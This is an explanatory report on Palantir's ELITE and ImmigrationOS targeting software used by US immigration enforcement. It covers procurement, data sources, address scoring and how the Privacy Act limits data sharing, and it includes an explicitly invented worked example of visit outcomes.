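# Palantir targeting systems in US immigration enforcement and the law on data use and due process

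## Who runs immigration enforcement, and what has Palantir built for it?

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the federal agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States. Palantir Technologies, an American data-analysis company, has supplied it with software for more than a decade, and since 2025 that software has helped deportation officers decide whom to look for and where. The controversy centres on ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), a map that shows officers possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely the listed address is to be current. Some of those addresses come from the federal health department. Critics dispute whether ICE may use such records this way, and what an officer needs beyond a mapped address before making an arrest.

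### The agency and its two branches

ICE enforces immigration law in the interior of the country. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Two other DHS agencies also handle immigration. Customs and Border Protection polices the borders and ports of entry, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services decides applications for green cards and citizenship.

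Deportation officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) work in Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), the branch that finds, detains and deports people. ICE's criminal investigators work in Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which has traditionally pursued terrorism, sex trafficking and drug smuggling. HSI made 34,974 criminal arrests in one year, according to a 2022 Palantir release on Business Wire.

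The division between the branches has become less clear. In January 2025 President Trump ordered HSI to put immigration enforcement ahead of national security, according to *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025), a Washington Post report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE also added more than 12,000 employees in a fast-tracked hiring drive.

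### Why deportation is mostly a civil matter

Being in the country without permission or overstaying a visa makes a person removable but is generally not a crime. Crossing the border unlawfully is a crime, usually a misdemeanor, and coming back after a deportation can be a felony. Federal prosecutors bring those cases in ordinary criminal courts. Deportation is a separate process, because the Supreme Court has held since 1893 that it is not punishment for a crime.

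A contested removal case goes to an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, not the judicial branch. There is no jury, and the government does not pay for the immigrant's lawyer. In some cases, such as when someone is caught soon after entering, an officer can order removal without a judge. ICE's case against an immigrant with a criminal conviction is usually civil too. A criminal court has already dealt with the offence, and ICE uses the conviction as a ground for removal.

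An administrative warrant is an immigration arrest warrant signed by an immigration officer rather than a judge. A judicial warrant comes from a judge who has found probable cause, and it can authorise officers to search a home.

People who think ICE has broken the rules on data often sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside an agency's action as unlawful or as "arbitrary and capricious", roughly meaning that the agency did not reasonably explain it. Such cases take years, so plaintiffs usually ask early for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side while the case continues. A judge who grants one has found that the plaintiffs will probably win, but has not yet decided the case.

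### FALCON and ICM, the investigators' tools

Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and others founded Palantir in 2003, and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, was an early investor. Its main products, Gotham and Foundry, connect databases so that users can search them together and see links among people, places and events. In *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System*, written for the American Immigration Council, Hubbard (2025) compares them to smart dashboards.

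FALCON was the first of these tools at ICE. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, an American Civil Liberties Union overview (Feng and Stanley, 2026), dates its start to 2012, while Hubbard says Palantir has supplied ICE with FALCON and its successor systems since 2013. DHS said in late 2025 that Palantir had been a contractor for 14 years, which suggests that its contracting began in 2011.

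According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the Guardian's reporting, ICE used Palantir's FALCON until 2022 to track the locations of agents and targets during operations, share notes from encounters in real time, and search public and private databases for names, vehicles and passport details. FALCON therefore helped ICE officers locate people in the field before ELITE did.

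Palantir's larger system is Investigative Case Management (ICM), where HSI agents keep their case files. The original contract dates from September 26, 2014. ICE (2019) released a copy with the price blacked out, in response to a records request by the Electronic Privacy Information Center. ICM was the new front end for TECS, an ageing database that ICE had inherited from the old customs service. Agents can use ICM to link a person's records across several systems, search phone numbers and addresses, and connect cases. The software also merges duplicate entries into a single record for each subject.

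ICM has always had uses beyond criminal work. ICE has described it as also supporting action against immigration violators, through a connection to a system that manages final orders of removal. It covers citizens as well as immigrants, since HSI investigates both.

ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019) gives the agency's reasons for awarding Palantir another $49.9 million of ICM work without opening it to all suppliers. The next order, in September 2022, was for five years and up to $95.9 million. ICE nominally opened it to competition and received one bid, according to HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records. Palantir did all of its 2025 work for deportation officers under this order.

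### ImmigrationOS and Palantir's change of policy

During Trump's first term, Palantir said it would not work directly with ERO. Courtney Bowman, its director of privacy and civil liberties, explained the policy to Amnesty International in 2020, citing possible human rights violations at the border and "risks of disproportionate immigration enforcement inside the U.S." The company limited its ICE work to HSI, though The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that HSI's work overlapped somewhat with raids on undocumented immigrants.

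In 2025 Palantir dropped the distinction, telling employees that the national conversation on immigration had shifted and that supporting ICE's mission now meant working with ERO as well. Some staff resigned, and 13 former employees accused the leadership of complicity in "normalizing authoritarianism". Karp defended the work, telling Wired that he had pulled products when he thought clients were using them in violation of the company's code of conduct, and that the immigration software was not such a case. In July 2025 Palantir wrote to Amnesty that it was "not an oversight authority" over the executive branch, and that its role was to be a responsible contractor and uphold the law.

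The product was ImmigrationOS, short for Immigration Lifecycle Operating System. 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* broke the story in April 2025 from procurement records, one of which described the aim as "complete target analysis of known populations". ICE then set out the purposes itself. In ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the public notice of the April 11 award, the agency asked for:

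- **targeting and enforcement prioritization**, to streamline the selection and arrest of people whom ICE ranks as priorities, especially members of transnational criminal organizations, violent criminals and visa overstays;
- **self-deportation tracking**, to see in near real time who is leaving the country voluntarily;
- **an "immigration lifecycle process"**, to manage a case from identification to removal with less time and cost.

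According to the notice, the customer was ERO, ICE's deportation branch. ICE modified the 2022 ICM order instead of signing a new contract, and it wanted a prototype before September 25, 2025. ImmigrationOS is built on ICM and shares its data connections, so the deportation branch gained a system based on one Palantir had built for criminal investigators.

ICE's two ImmigrationOS awards total about $60 million, twice the $30 million through 2027 that press accounts such as Fortune (2026) often give. The trade site OrangeSlices explained in *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* that $30 million paid for only the first five and a half months of a two-year effort. On September 25 ICE added a second sum of almost the same size. The ceiling on the whole ICM order rose by $63.5 million, from $95.9 million to $159.4 million, and the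 two awards would account for nearly all of the increase.

Late in 2025, neither ICE nor Palantir would disclose how many people the system tracked, which agencies supplied its data, or what safeguards it had against mistaken identity. But Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told the New York Times that the system covered border encounters and applications for asylum and benefits. The company also said it does not track US citizens related to undocumented immigrants.

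### Which contract pays for ELITE?

ELITE became publicly known in January 2026, when 404 Media's *'ELITE'* described it using internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony. Deportation officers had it on their phones by that winter's enforcement surge in Minneapolis. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app now comes standard on every deportation officer's phone.

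Accounts conflict on how ICE bought ELITE. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that campaigns on immigrants' rights, calls it an ICM app (AFSC, 2026). 404 Media found the tool's full name in a $29.9 million "supplemental agreement" with Palantir that began in September 2025, which appears to be a separate deal.

The ELITE money appears to be the ImmigrationOS renewal, and it almost certainly was not a separate contract. According to a copy of the official award notice in HigherGov's *Investigative Case Management (ICM) Immigration OS Continued Support* (2025), ICE renewed ImmigrationOS on September 25, 2025 for $29,898,236. The contractor, month and sum match those for ELITE. The notice also carries the number of the 2022 ICM order, which is consistent with a supplemental agreement, a change to an existing federal contract that both sides sign.

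The public record does not show whether ELITE is a component of ImmigrationOS or a distinct tool that ICE paid for in the same transaction. The text of the notice covers licences and maintenance for ImmigrationOS and does not mention ELITE. *From Records to Raids*, a legal analysis from September (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), still called the exact contractual relationship unresolved.

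Spending on the ICM order had reached $150.7 million by April 2026, and the order was due to end on May 4, according to data on Voidly. A new one-year order worth $86.3 million began the next day, for modernizing deportation operations and the "enforcement case management system" (HigherGov, 2026). The timing and description suggest that the new order now covers ImmigrationOS, and perhaps ELITE, though the listing names neither.

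The new order falls under a much larger five-year purchase agreement that DHS signed with Palantir on February 12, 2026. The agreement lets agencies across the department buy Palantir's software without holding a separate competition each time, according to SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI and data analytics* (2026). It has a ceiling of $1 billion, of which DHS had committed about $105 million by late May. The government's procurement database, FPDS (2026), classes the agreement as both "Full and Open Competition" and "Only One Source", with one offer received. Both labels can be true because Palantir holds its place on a general federal price list that is open to many vendors, while DHS considered only Palantir for this agreement. The "full and open" label on a Palantir order therefore does not show that any other vendor had a real chance at it.

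### The case for skipping competition, and the case against

Federal purchasing rules normally require agencies to let suppliers compete, with exceptions for urgent needs and for work that only one supplier can do. ICE relied on both exceptions in April 2025. In the justification that OrangeSlices reproduced, ICE wrote that without the new tools it could not properly carry out the president's executive orders or go after groups such as the gangs MS-13 and Tren de Aragua. It argued that only Palantir could deliver in time because the company's software was already running at ICE, took in data from the agency, the rest of DHS and outside sources, and had the security approval that can take a new system months to obtain. ICE also cited Palantir's "deep institutional knowledge" from more than ten years of work with the agency.

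Apart from the executive orders, each of those advantages comes from earlier awards to Palantir, which is what critics object to. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues accept that ICE has a plausible case on urgency and compatibility, but they argue that vendor lock-in "cannot automatically become its own justification", because an agency could then turn one purchase into indefinite control by a single supplier. They also argue that DHS may have violated the Competition in Contracting Act, the 1984 law behind the competition rules.

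The renewal strengthens the objection. Urgency might excuse a rushed award in April, when ICE wanted a prototype within months. By September the prototype existed, and ICE used it as a reason not to consider other companies, saying only Palantir could support it.

ICE has better evidence for a related decision, its choice of Palantir to replace ICM itself. It asked the industry for information in July 2024, received more than fifty responses and watched demonstrations of competing products before choosing Palantir, according to its notice on HigherGov. Palantir promised full deployment in ten months, compared with 18 to 24 for its rivals, according to Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone*. The January 2026 notice in HigherGov's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) Investigative Case Management (ICM)* also gives ICE some protection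 by requiring that the agency own all of its transactional data and be able to get government information back at no extra cost. This market research did not cover the targeting tools, but it shows that ICE looked at alternatives for the system underneath them.

ICE has also tried to build its own analytics platform, RAVEn, on which HSI spent more than $150 million. In August 2026 the DHS inspector general found that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it, and ICE has begun to shut it down. In October 2026 ICE published a decision to move another system, the case records behind US visa screening, onto Palantir's platform, and cancelled a planned competition to support the old system. Its five-page justification included no price, schedule or explanation of why it had picked Palantir. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting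 competition*, considers a move to software that already works the sound engineering choice after RAVEn's failure. He also thinks that every system ICE moves onto Palantir's platform makes the next move cheaper and leaving harder.

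## How does ELITE turn records into people and places to target?

ELITE began as a prototype that showed officers the criminal history and location of people with a final order of removal, the decision that ends a deportation case in the government's favour. Palantir engineers built it in the spring of 2025 during a three-week sprint at an HSI laboratory. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* reproduces in full the internal page on which Palantir described the work. ICE then expanded the ICM contract, and DHS gives June 7, 2025 as the date ELITE became operational.

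Most of what outsiders know about ELITE comes from three documents. The most detailed is the officers' user guide, which 404 Media published in retyped form in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* in January 2026. The second, DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, is the tool's entry in the department's 2025 inventory of AI uses. The third is a letter that Palantir (2026) sent on March 6 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The guide covers the whole tool, DHS mostly describes its AI, and Palantir explains what ICE should use it for. These differences in focus account for some, but not all, of the disagreement among the documents.

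### The records that go in

The guide lists three sources of addresses: the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), US Citizenship and Immigration Services, and "CLEAR", which it does not explain. As 404 Media pointed out, Thomson Reuters sells a data product called CLEAR and has had repeated contracts with ICE. Feng and Stanley think this is most likely the CLEAR in the guide. The product gives police access to a large store of commercially gathered personal data.

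According to DHS, ELITE also uses ICE's own files. Its AI component processes records that include rap sheets, warrants and the Enforcement Integrated Database, where ICE keeps its arrest, detention and removal records. ELITE connects to the systems that hold encounters, cases and detentions, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the guide. Palantir emphasises records that should keep someone off a target list. It says the data show whether a court has put a person's removal on hold and whether the person has an immigration status that rules out removal.

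There is no complete public list of ELITE's data sources. According to the guide, ELITE was "integrating new data sources" to cut officers' workload, so even an accurate list from January 2026 would probably be out of date by now. In September, Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues wrote that the public still did not know the precise sources. Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights group, has sued ICE to obtain its agreements with other agencies and its ImmigrationOS training material, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

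Many accounts name Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, as a source. The guide, as 404 Media reported it, names only HHS, which runs Medicaid but also houses the office that cares for unaccompanied migrant children. EFF made the reasonable guess that the data came from Medicaid on the day the story broke. Later court filings showed that ICE had given Palantir a Medicaid file covering millions of people, some of them in the country legally, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir says the file has since been purged. The filings make Medicaid a likelier source for ELITE, but Palantir's having the file does not prove that its addresses ever appeared on an officer's map.

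ELITE may use outside records only to update the addresses of people ICE already has on file, which would fit Palantir's statement that ELITE locates "known foreign nationals who meet criteria for removal". Or it may use them to add new people to the map. Medicaid data would be a poor source for that, because they may not separate the people ICE can deport from those it cannot. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) quotes an analysis by the health policy group KFF, which wrote that if the government's data resemble the version researchers use, nobody could isolate the immigrants who are not lawfully present. Neither ICE nor Palantir has said publicly which of the two ELITE does.

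### Matching the records to one person

Records from different agencies rarely use the same format. One may list an address as "12 Oak St Apt 4" and another as "12 Oak Street, #4", and software has to convert both to a standard form before it can match them to the same place. DHS calls addresses in this standard form "normalized address data".

A harder job, which statisticians call record linkage, is deciding whether two records concern the same person. It is easy when both records carry the same Alien Number, the unique number that the government assigns to an immigrant. Commercial records are unlikely to include one, so a match may have to rest on a name and a date of birth, which two people can share. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 men have the same first and last name and that their birthdays fall evenly over forty years. There would be 499,500 possible pairs of men and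 about 14,600 possible birth dates, so about 34 pairs would share both name and birth date. Middle names or past addresses would distinguish most of them, if the software uses that information.

Neither DHS's inventory entry nor Palantir's letter explains ELITE's matching rules or gives a false-match rate. Palantir's internal page did recognise the general problem, calling poor data quality a "significant risk" in immigration enforcement and describing agencies with fragmented records that their own staff did not fully trust. The company argued that its software would help, partly by adding favourable information to a person's file as well as unfavourable. This is a fair argument for linking records, because a correct match would show an officer a court order blocking a deportation, and an officer who never sees that order may arrest someone he should have left alone.

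Palantir denies building a "master database" and says that each government customer's copy of its software is legally and technically separate. EFF replied that it had never alleged a single central database. Its concern is that ICE can search many databases through one screen, so for the agent using it, their separation can be "a distinction without a difference". Both descriptions are compatible with the guide, since ELITE could leave every source database where it is and still show an officer one combined file on a person.

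### The map and its filters

Officers can start from a person or a place. To start from a person, an officer types in a name, a date of birth or an Alien Number, and ELITE returns the matching records. Under the guide, officers can do this for up to 50 people at once. This is an ordinary lookup of the kind police databases have offered for decades.

To start from a place, the officer opens what the guide calls the "Geospatial Lead Sourcing Tab", a map of the country with pins for possible targets. Four groups of filters narrow the pins: "Bios & IDs", "Location", "Operations" and "Criminality". The officer can pick people one at a time or draw a shape on the map to see everyone inside it who passes the filters. A heat map shows where the pins cluster.

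Under "Criminality", the difference between an arrest, a charge and a conviction matters a good deal. Palantir says officers use ELITE for people "with final orders of removal or with high severity criminal charges". People in the first group have been through the removal process, at least on paper. A criminal charge is only an accusation and does not by itself settle whether ICE may deport someone.

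The operations filter includes "Special Operations", which the guide defines as "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action". Officers learn from their superiors or from "broadcasts" when to use it. 404 Media mentioned this feature alongside the Minneapolis surge, which focused partly on the city's Somali community, most of whom are US citizens. The outlet did not report that ICE had built a target group around that community.

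Officers may need to turn off ELITE's normal safeguards during special operations, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. EFF quotes the guide's reason, which is to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". The map can then include people whom ELITE would normally screen out. Palantir's account suggests that in ordinary use the map mainly shows people with final orders or serious charges, and EFF thinks the ability to turn off the safeguards directly conflicts with Palantir's narrow description of the tool. It does weaken Palantir's assurance about who appears on the map, but a Special Operations group is still a list of people whom someone at ICE chose in advance, and an officer could use it to look for each of them individually.

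Palantir also says in its letter that ELITE is meant to find specific people and is "not for mass prioritization" of locations where many potential detainees might live. But the drawn shape and the heat map support that use, and an officer in an Oregon case testified that ICE sometimes uses ELITE to see how densely such people live in an area. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that the tool appears designed for neighbourhood operations, in which officers wait in public for people to come out. The design allows such operations, but a map with shape selection is also a sensible way to plan a morning's visits to several people who live near one another, and an outsider cannot tell the two uses apart from the software alone.

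### From a pin to a target list

Selecting a pin opens the person's dossier, which contains their name, photograph, Alien Number, date of birth and full address. It also lists the address confidence score and the agency or company that supplied the address. Listing the source is useful because an officer may have good reason to trust one source more than another.

Officers then compile lists of the people they want, supervisors approve the selections, and teams go out to make arrests. Officers can also export the lists. DHS describes much the same sequence, in which officers review the leads, decide which are "actionable" and share those across offices. It says in its entry that officers "review and validate" what the AI produces and that arrests follow from a full investigation.

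The guide, too, leaves the legal question to the officer, who must "confirm removability prior to action". So ICE did not intend a pin on the map to settle whether a person is deportable. It is much harder to know how thorough this check is in practice. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues list the human-review safeguards and the officers' training among the missing facts. Nobody outside ICE knows how long an officer spends on each name, or how often a supervisor strikes one off.

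Palantir points to its audit log, a permanent record of every action on the platform from the moment data arrives. Such a log could show which officer drew a shape around which streets and which filters that officer had switched off. EFF responds that logs protect people only if someone reads them and acts on what they find. The log can also record that an officer exported a list, but it cannot track the copy outside the platform.

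### What the address confidence score measures

The address score runs up to 100 and depends on where the address came from and how recent the data is. The guide's two examples are 98.95 and 77.25. An address that a benefits agency updated last month should presumably score higher than one from a ten-year-old arrest record. Neither ICE nor Palantir has published the formula, the weight of each source or any test of the results, so the public cannot check whether the scores are accurate to two decimal places.

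A simple test would be to take all the addresses that scored close to 80 and count how many were current. If about 80 in every 100 were, the score is calibrated, meaning that its numbers can be read as percentages. ICE should have the data for this, since its officers visit these addresses and it pays skip tracers, private investigators who specialise in finding people, to verify them. An error rate from ICE's own visits would be better evidence of ELITE's accuracy than anything now public, but ICE has not released one.

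Accounts of the score tend to overstate what it measures. Loftus describes it as a rating of how accurate the information on a target is. Biometric Update describes it as the likelihood that the person is "currently located" at the address, and one officer gave similar testimony in Oregon. The source and date of a record can help indicate where someone lives, but not whether that person is home at a given time or whether the criminal history in the dossier is correct.

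A false match is a particular danger if the score depends only on an address's source and date. ELITE could attach a stranger's address to someone's file, and the officer would see a high score for the wrong home if the address were recent and came from a trusted source.

### Prediction, record linkage and AI

ELITE mostly links and searches existing records rather than making predictions. It joins immigration files to commercial addresses, shows every pin inside a shape drawn on the map, and filters by criminal history. Only the confidence score estimates something unknown, namely whether an old address record is still true. Neither DHS nor Palantir describes any feature that forecasts who will commit a crime or calculates who is deportable.

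ELITE's one documented use of AI is to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, where they often sit in hard-to-read text. According to DHS's entry, it does this with commercially available large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The models' makers trained them on public data, and ICE did not use its own records to develop them, though the models process ICE records when the tool is running. FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, described the same use when the inventory came out. Palantir also supplies ICE with a separate tool that uses a language model to summarize tips from the public, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. Nothing in DHS's entry on ELITE suggests that its models write about people or choose whom to target.

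A warrant may contain several addresses, such as the suspect's home, the scene of the offence and the courthouse. A model that picks the wrong one could put a person's map pin on somebody else's house. DHS relies on officers to catch such errors and has not said how often they occur.

No public source shows a machine-learning model behind the confidence score. DHS writes that the AI's role is "limited to data extraction and normalization". If that description is complete, the score comes from a simpler rule, perhaps a table of weights. The user guide refers to "advanced analytics", but that phrase could cover almost any calculation.

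The same entry is less convincing as a description of ELITE as a whole. In explaining why it did not class the tool as a high-impact use of AI, DHS wrote that ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data". But a few lines earlier DHS calls them "enriched leads", and the guide shows photographs, dossiers, maps and target lists. Feng and Stanley conclude that the inventory "appears to significantly understate" the product's scope and power. They are right about the product as a whole, though DHS may still be right about its AI, which on the available evidence does little more than read addresses.

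### What a score of 80 means for 100 visits

A worked example shows how little an officer can learn from the score about the person at the address. **All the numbers in it are invented** because ICE has not published the real ones.

If officers look for 100 people at addresses that all score 80, and the score is perfectly calibrated, 80 of those people still live there. The other 20 have moved, so anyone who answers the door at their old addresses is someone else.

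Now suppose that 60 of every 100 people on the map are removable, meaning that ICE may lawfully deport them. The rest might have a green card, a pending case that protects them for now, or a court order that blocks removal. If removable people are as likely as anyone else to have a current address, the share of visits that find a removable person is the score multiplied by the removable share:

0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

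So 48 of the 100 visits go to the home of a removable person, and 32 go to the home of someone ICE cannot legally deport. More than half the visits would not lead to someone ICE could remove, even though the score was exactly right. Some of the 48 would also be out at work when the officers knocked.

The map may also include naturalized citizens, whom ICE cannot deport. If 50 of them, with equally good addresses, are added for every 100 people already on the map, it has 150 people, of whom 60 are removable. The removable share drops from 60 percent to 40 percent. Every address still scores 80, but the share of visits that would find a removable target is now 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, or 32 in 100.

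| People on the map (invented figures) | Removable share | Visits that find a removable person | Visits that find someone ICE may not deport | Visits where the person has moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filters, mostly final orders | 90% | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Looser filters | 60% | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| Looser filters plus naturalized citizens | 40% | 32 | 48 | 20 |

The first row roughly matches the tool Palantir describes. If nearly everyone on the map has a final order and nothing blocks their removal, most of the wasted visits come from old addresses, and a better score would prevent many of them. In the last row, the bigger problem is who is on the map. Even perfect addresses would raise the result only from 32 to 40.

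It is disputed whether naturalized citizens appear on the map. According to Feng and Stanley, ICE agents testified that the app counts people with an "immigration nexus", which covers anyone who has dealt with an immigration agency, including people who later became citizens. 404 Media's account of the testimony links the phrase to a different search, checks on licence plates in the area. Palantir's letter mentions only foreign nationals. There is therefore a serious possibility that the map includes citizens, as in the example, but this has not been established.

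If they are there, raising the minimum score might not help, and a very high minimum could even tilt the list towards people ICE may not deport. Settled citizens with a lease, a steady job and health insurance tend to leave recent records in many databases, while people avoiding deportation have reasons not to.

Counting pins is even riskier when officers are choosing between places. Suppose every address on two blocks scores 80. The first block has 40 pins, 30 of them for removable people. The second has 60 pins, but only 20 are for removable people, because many of its residents are citizens. The second block looks better on the heat map, with 48 mapped people probably living there, compared with 32 in the first. But officers could expect to find 24 removable people in the first block and only 16 in the second. If they followed the map, they would go to the block with fewer people to arrest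 and more residents they should leave alone (32, compared with 8 in the first).

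## Does the Privacy Act limit the records these systems may use?

The Privacy Act of 1974, the general federal law on how agencies collect, use and share files about people, places some limits on the records these systems may use. It limits what other agencies, such as the health department, may give ICE. It has much less effect on records ICE already holds, because ICE has exempted its enforcement systems from many of the Act's requirements. The Act also protects only US citizens and green-card holders, so most of the people ICE wants to deport have no rights under it.

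### The rule against sharing

In the 1960s there were proposals for a federal data centre that would gather many agencies' files and identify the people in them, probably by Social Security number. Public outcry led to congressional hearings and eventually to the Privacy Act. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan recounts this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on SAVE, a DHS system for checking citizenship. She quotes the hope, expressed in the legislative record, of making a "1984" dossier on a citizen "legally impossible".

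The Act applies to a "system of records", which the U.S. Code defines as a group of records "from which information is retrieved by the name of the individual" or by another identifier. The agency must actually look people up this way, so a database doesn't qualify just because it contains names. ELITE appears to qualify, since officers can search it for a name or an Alien Number. Its map alone would be a harder case, because an officer who draws a shape on it finds people by location. DHS might also argue that ELITE only displays records from other systems, which have their own notices.

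The Privacy Act's central rule is that "no agency shall disclose any record" in a system of records to another agency or person without the written consent of the person concerned, unless one of thirteen exceptions applies. HHS therefore needs an exception to send Medicaid enrollees' addresses to ICE, unless the enrollees agreed to it.

### The exceptions ICE can use

The broadest exception for ICE lets an agency's own staff see any record they need for their work. DHS treats the whole department as one agency for this purpose, and its notices allow sharing with any DHS component that needs the information. An address on a green-card application to US Citizenship and Immigration Services can therefore reach ICE without anyone's consent. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) uses court records from Maine to show how ICE's data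 on people can also feed screening by Customs and Border Protection.

To share records with another department, agencies usually rely on a "routine use", a disclosure that they have announced in advance and whose purpose is "compatible with the purpose for which [the record] was collected". Courts have read "compatible" in different ways. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia required real convergence between the reason for collecting a record and the reason for disclosing it. The appeals court in Washington was more permissive in a 1993 Postal Service case, asking whether the disclosure would actually frustrate the original purpose.

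HHS collects Medicaid addresses to run a health programme, which has little in common with arresting people at home, so it would struggle to defend the disclosure as a routine use under the stricter reading. Under the looser reading, the dispute would be partly about evidence. Critics could argue that families will avoid Medicaid if the programme leads officers to their homes, and the government could answer that it can pay for health care and enforce immigration law at the same time.

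Agencies write their own routine uses and can add more after thirty days' public notice. Some are very broad. ICE's principal notice for arrest records, DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025), lets ICE share a record that indicates a "potential violation of law" with an appropriate authority in the United States or abroad. EPIC, the privacy group that obtained the ICM contract, had earlier urged ICE to remove routine uses and narrow its exemptions. But a new routine use cannot override a stricter statute. In the Federal Register (2025) notice for SAVE, DHS acknowledged that a 1986 immigration law bars using SAVE information for non-criminal immigration enforcement.

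Agencies may also disclose records for "a civil or criminal law enforcement activity", which includes deportation because the exception covers civil enforcement. But the head of the requesting agency must ask in writing, "specifying the particular portion desired" and the activity it is for. A request for the last known addresses of 200 named people with final removal orders would easily meet this requirement, while a continuing feed of everyone's address would be hard to reconcile with it. The government could argue that "portion" sets no maximum size, so a request for the names and addresses of all noncitizen enrollees would be specific enough, but that reading would leave the requirement with very little effect.

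The exception an agency relies on also affects whether people can find out that their records were shared. Agencies must log most disclosures outside the agency, keep the log for at least five years, and normally show it to the person concerned on request. They do not have to show disclosures made in response to a law enforcement request.

The ban binds only agencies, so it does not stop a company from selling addresses to ICE. DHS lists "third-party commercial data brokers" among the sources for its 2025 notice. But once ICE files a purchased address under someone's name, the address becomes an agency record, subject to the same duties as ICE's own files.

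### Relevance, accuracy and the exemptions

Under the Act, an agency may keep only information that is "relevant and necessary" to a purpose set by statute or executive order. Records used to make a decision about someone must be accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to that person. The agency must also publish a system of records notice that lists the types of people and records covered, the routine uses and the sources.

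The accuracy duty covers records that an agency uses in "making any determination about any individual". That seems to fit a tool that scores old addresses, but DHS describes ELITE's output as leads that officers check before acting. If a court agreed that a lead is not a determination, the duty would apply only when an officer decided to arrest someone. By then, an inaccurate lead could already have sent officers to the wrong home.

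Law enforcement agencies can also exempt their records from many of the Act's duties by issuing a rule. How much they can exempt depends on the type of file. The table compares the exemptions the Act permits with those ICE claimed in 2025 for its system of search, arrest and seizure records, which includes ICM.

| Duty | Criminal-enforcement files | Other investigative files | ICE's claim in 2025 |
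|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose only with consent or under an exception | Cannot exempt | Cannot exempt | Still applies |
| Publish the system's basic contents and routine uses | Cannot exempt | Cannot exempt | Still applies |
| Keep only relevant and necessary information | Can exempt | Can exempt | Exempt |
| Keep records accurate enough for fair decisions | Can exempt | Cannot exempt | Exempt |
| Let people see and correct their records | Can exempt | Can exempt | Exempt |
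| Face civil lawsuits under the Act | Can exempt | Cannot exempt | Exempt |

ICE needed the broader, criminal-enforcement exemption to avoid the Act's accuracy duty and lawsuits under the Act. That exemption covers only records about offenders or criminal investigations, held by a component whose "principal function" is enforcing criminal law. HSI fits that description. ERO, the deportation branch, fits less well because its work is mostly civil. Yet ERO's ImmigrationOS is an extension of HSI's ICM, and the 2025 notice covers administrative arrests as well as criminal ones.

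A citizen or green-card holder could therefore argue that ICE cannot extend the criminal exemption to ERO's civil files. If a court agreed, the accuracy duty and the right to sue would apply to those files again. ICE could reply that its civil and criminal work overlap, since an officer looking for someone to deport may find a person who has committed the felony of returning after removal.

Other ICE notices may be relevant. DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024) covers ICE's criminal arrest and immigration enforcement records. DHS (2021) set up another system of records for tools that let ICE staff "search, aggregate, and visualize" large volumes of information for criminal, civil and administrative enforcement. Later that year, DHS exempted that system from parts of the Act. The system's description would fit ELITE well, though it predates the tool by four years.

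ICE cannot exempt itself from the Privacy Act's rule on records of speech, protest and other activity that the First Amendment protects. An agency may keep such records only if a statute or the person authorises it, or if the records are pertinent to authorised law enforcement. This is an obvious rule for critics to use in cases like the July 2026 suit described in *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers* (Wilkins, 2026). The plaintiffs say DHS broke federal privacy law by secretly collecting data on people who document ICE operations.

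### How the Act applies to Palantir

When an agency hires a contractor to operate a system of records, the agency must make the Act's requirements apply to that system. The Act therefore still applies if ICE has Palantir run the software. Under the 2025 notice, ICE may give records to contractors who need them for its work, and those contractors must follow the same disclosure limits as DHS staff.

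The Act also treats the contractor's employees as agency employees under its criminal provisions. A Palantir engineer who knowingly and willfully gave protected records to someone with no right to them would commit a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $5,000. Only the government can prosecute, and the Act allows private lawsuits only against "the agency". A person harmed by a bad record in ELITE could therefore sue only ICE or DHS under the Act, even if Palantir's software had caused the error.

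### The people the Act leaves out

The Act defines an "individual" as "a citizen of the United States or an alien lawfully admitted for permanent residence". This excludes people who crossed the border unlawfully or overstayed a visa, as well as asylum seekers and students on valid visas. The Judicial Redress Act of 2015 gives citizens of certain designated countries, mainly in Europe, some of the same rights, but it does little for the Mexican and Central American families who make up much of ICE's caseload.

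The Privacy Act covers some of ICE's lawful targets, because green-card holders can lose that status and face deportation after certain crimes. It also covers people who should not be on the map, such as naturalized citizens.

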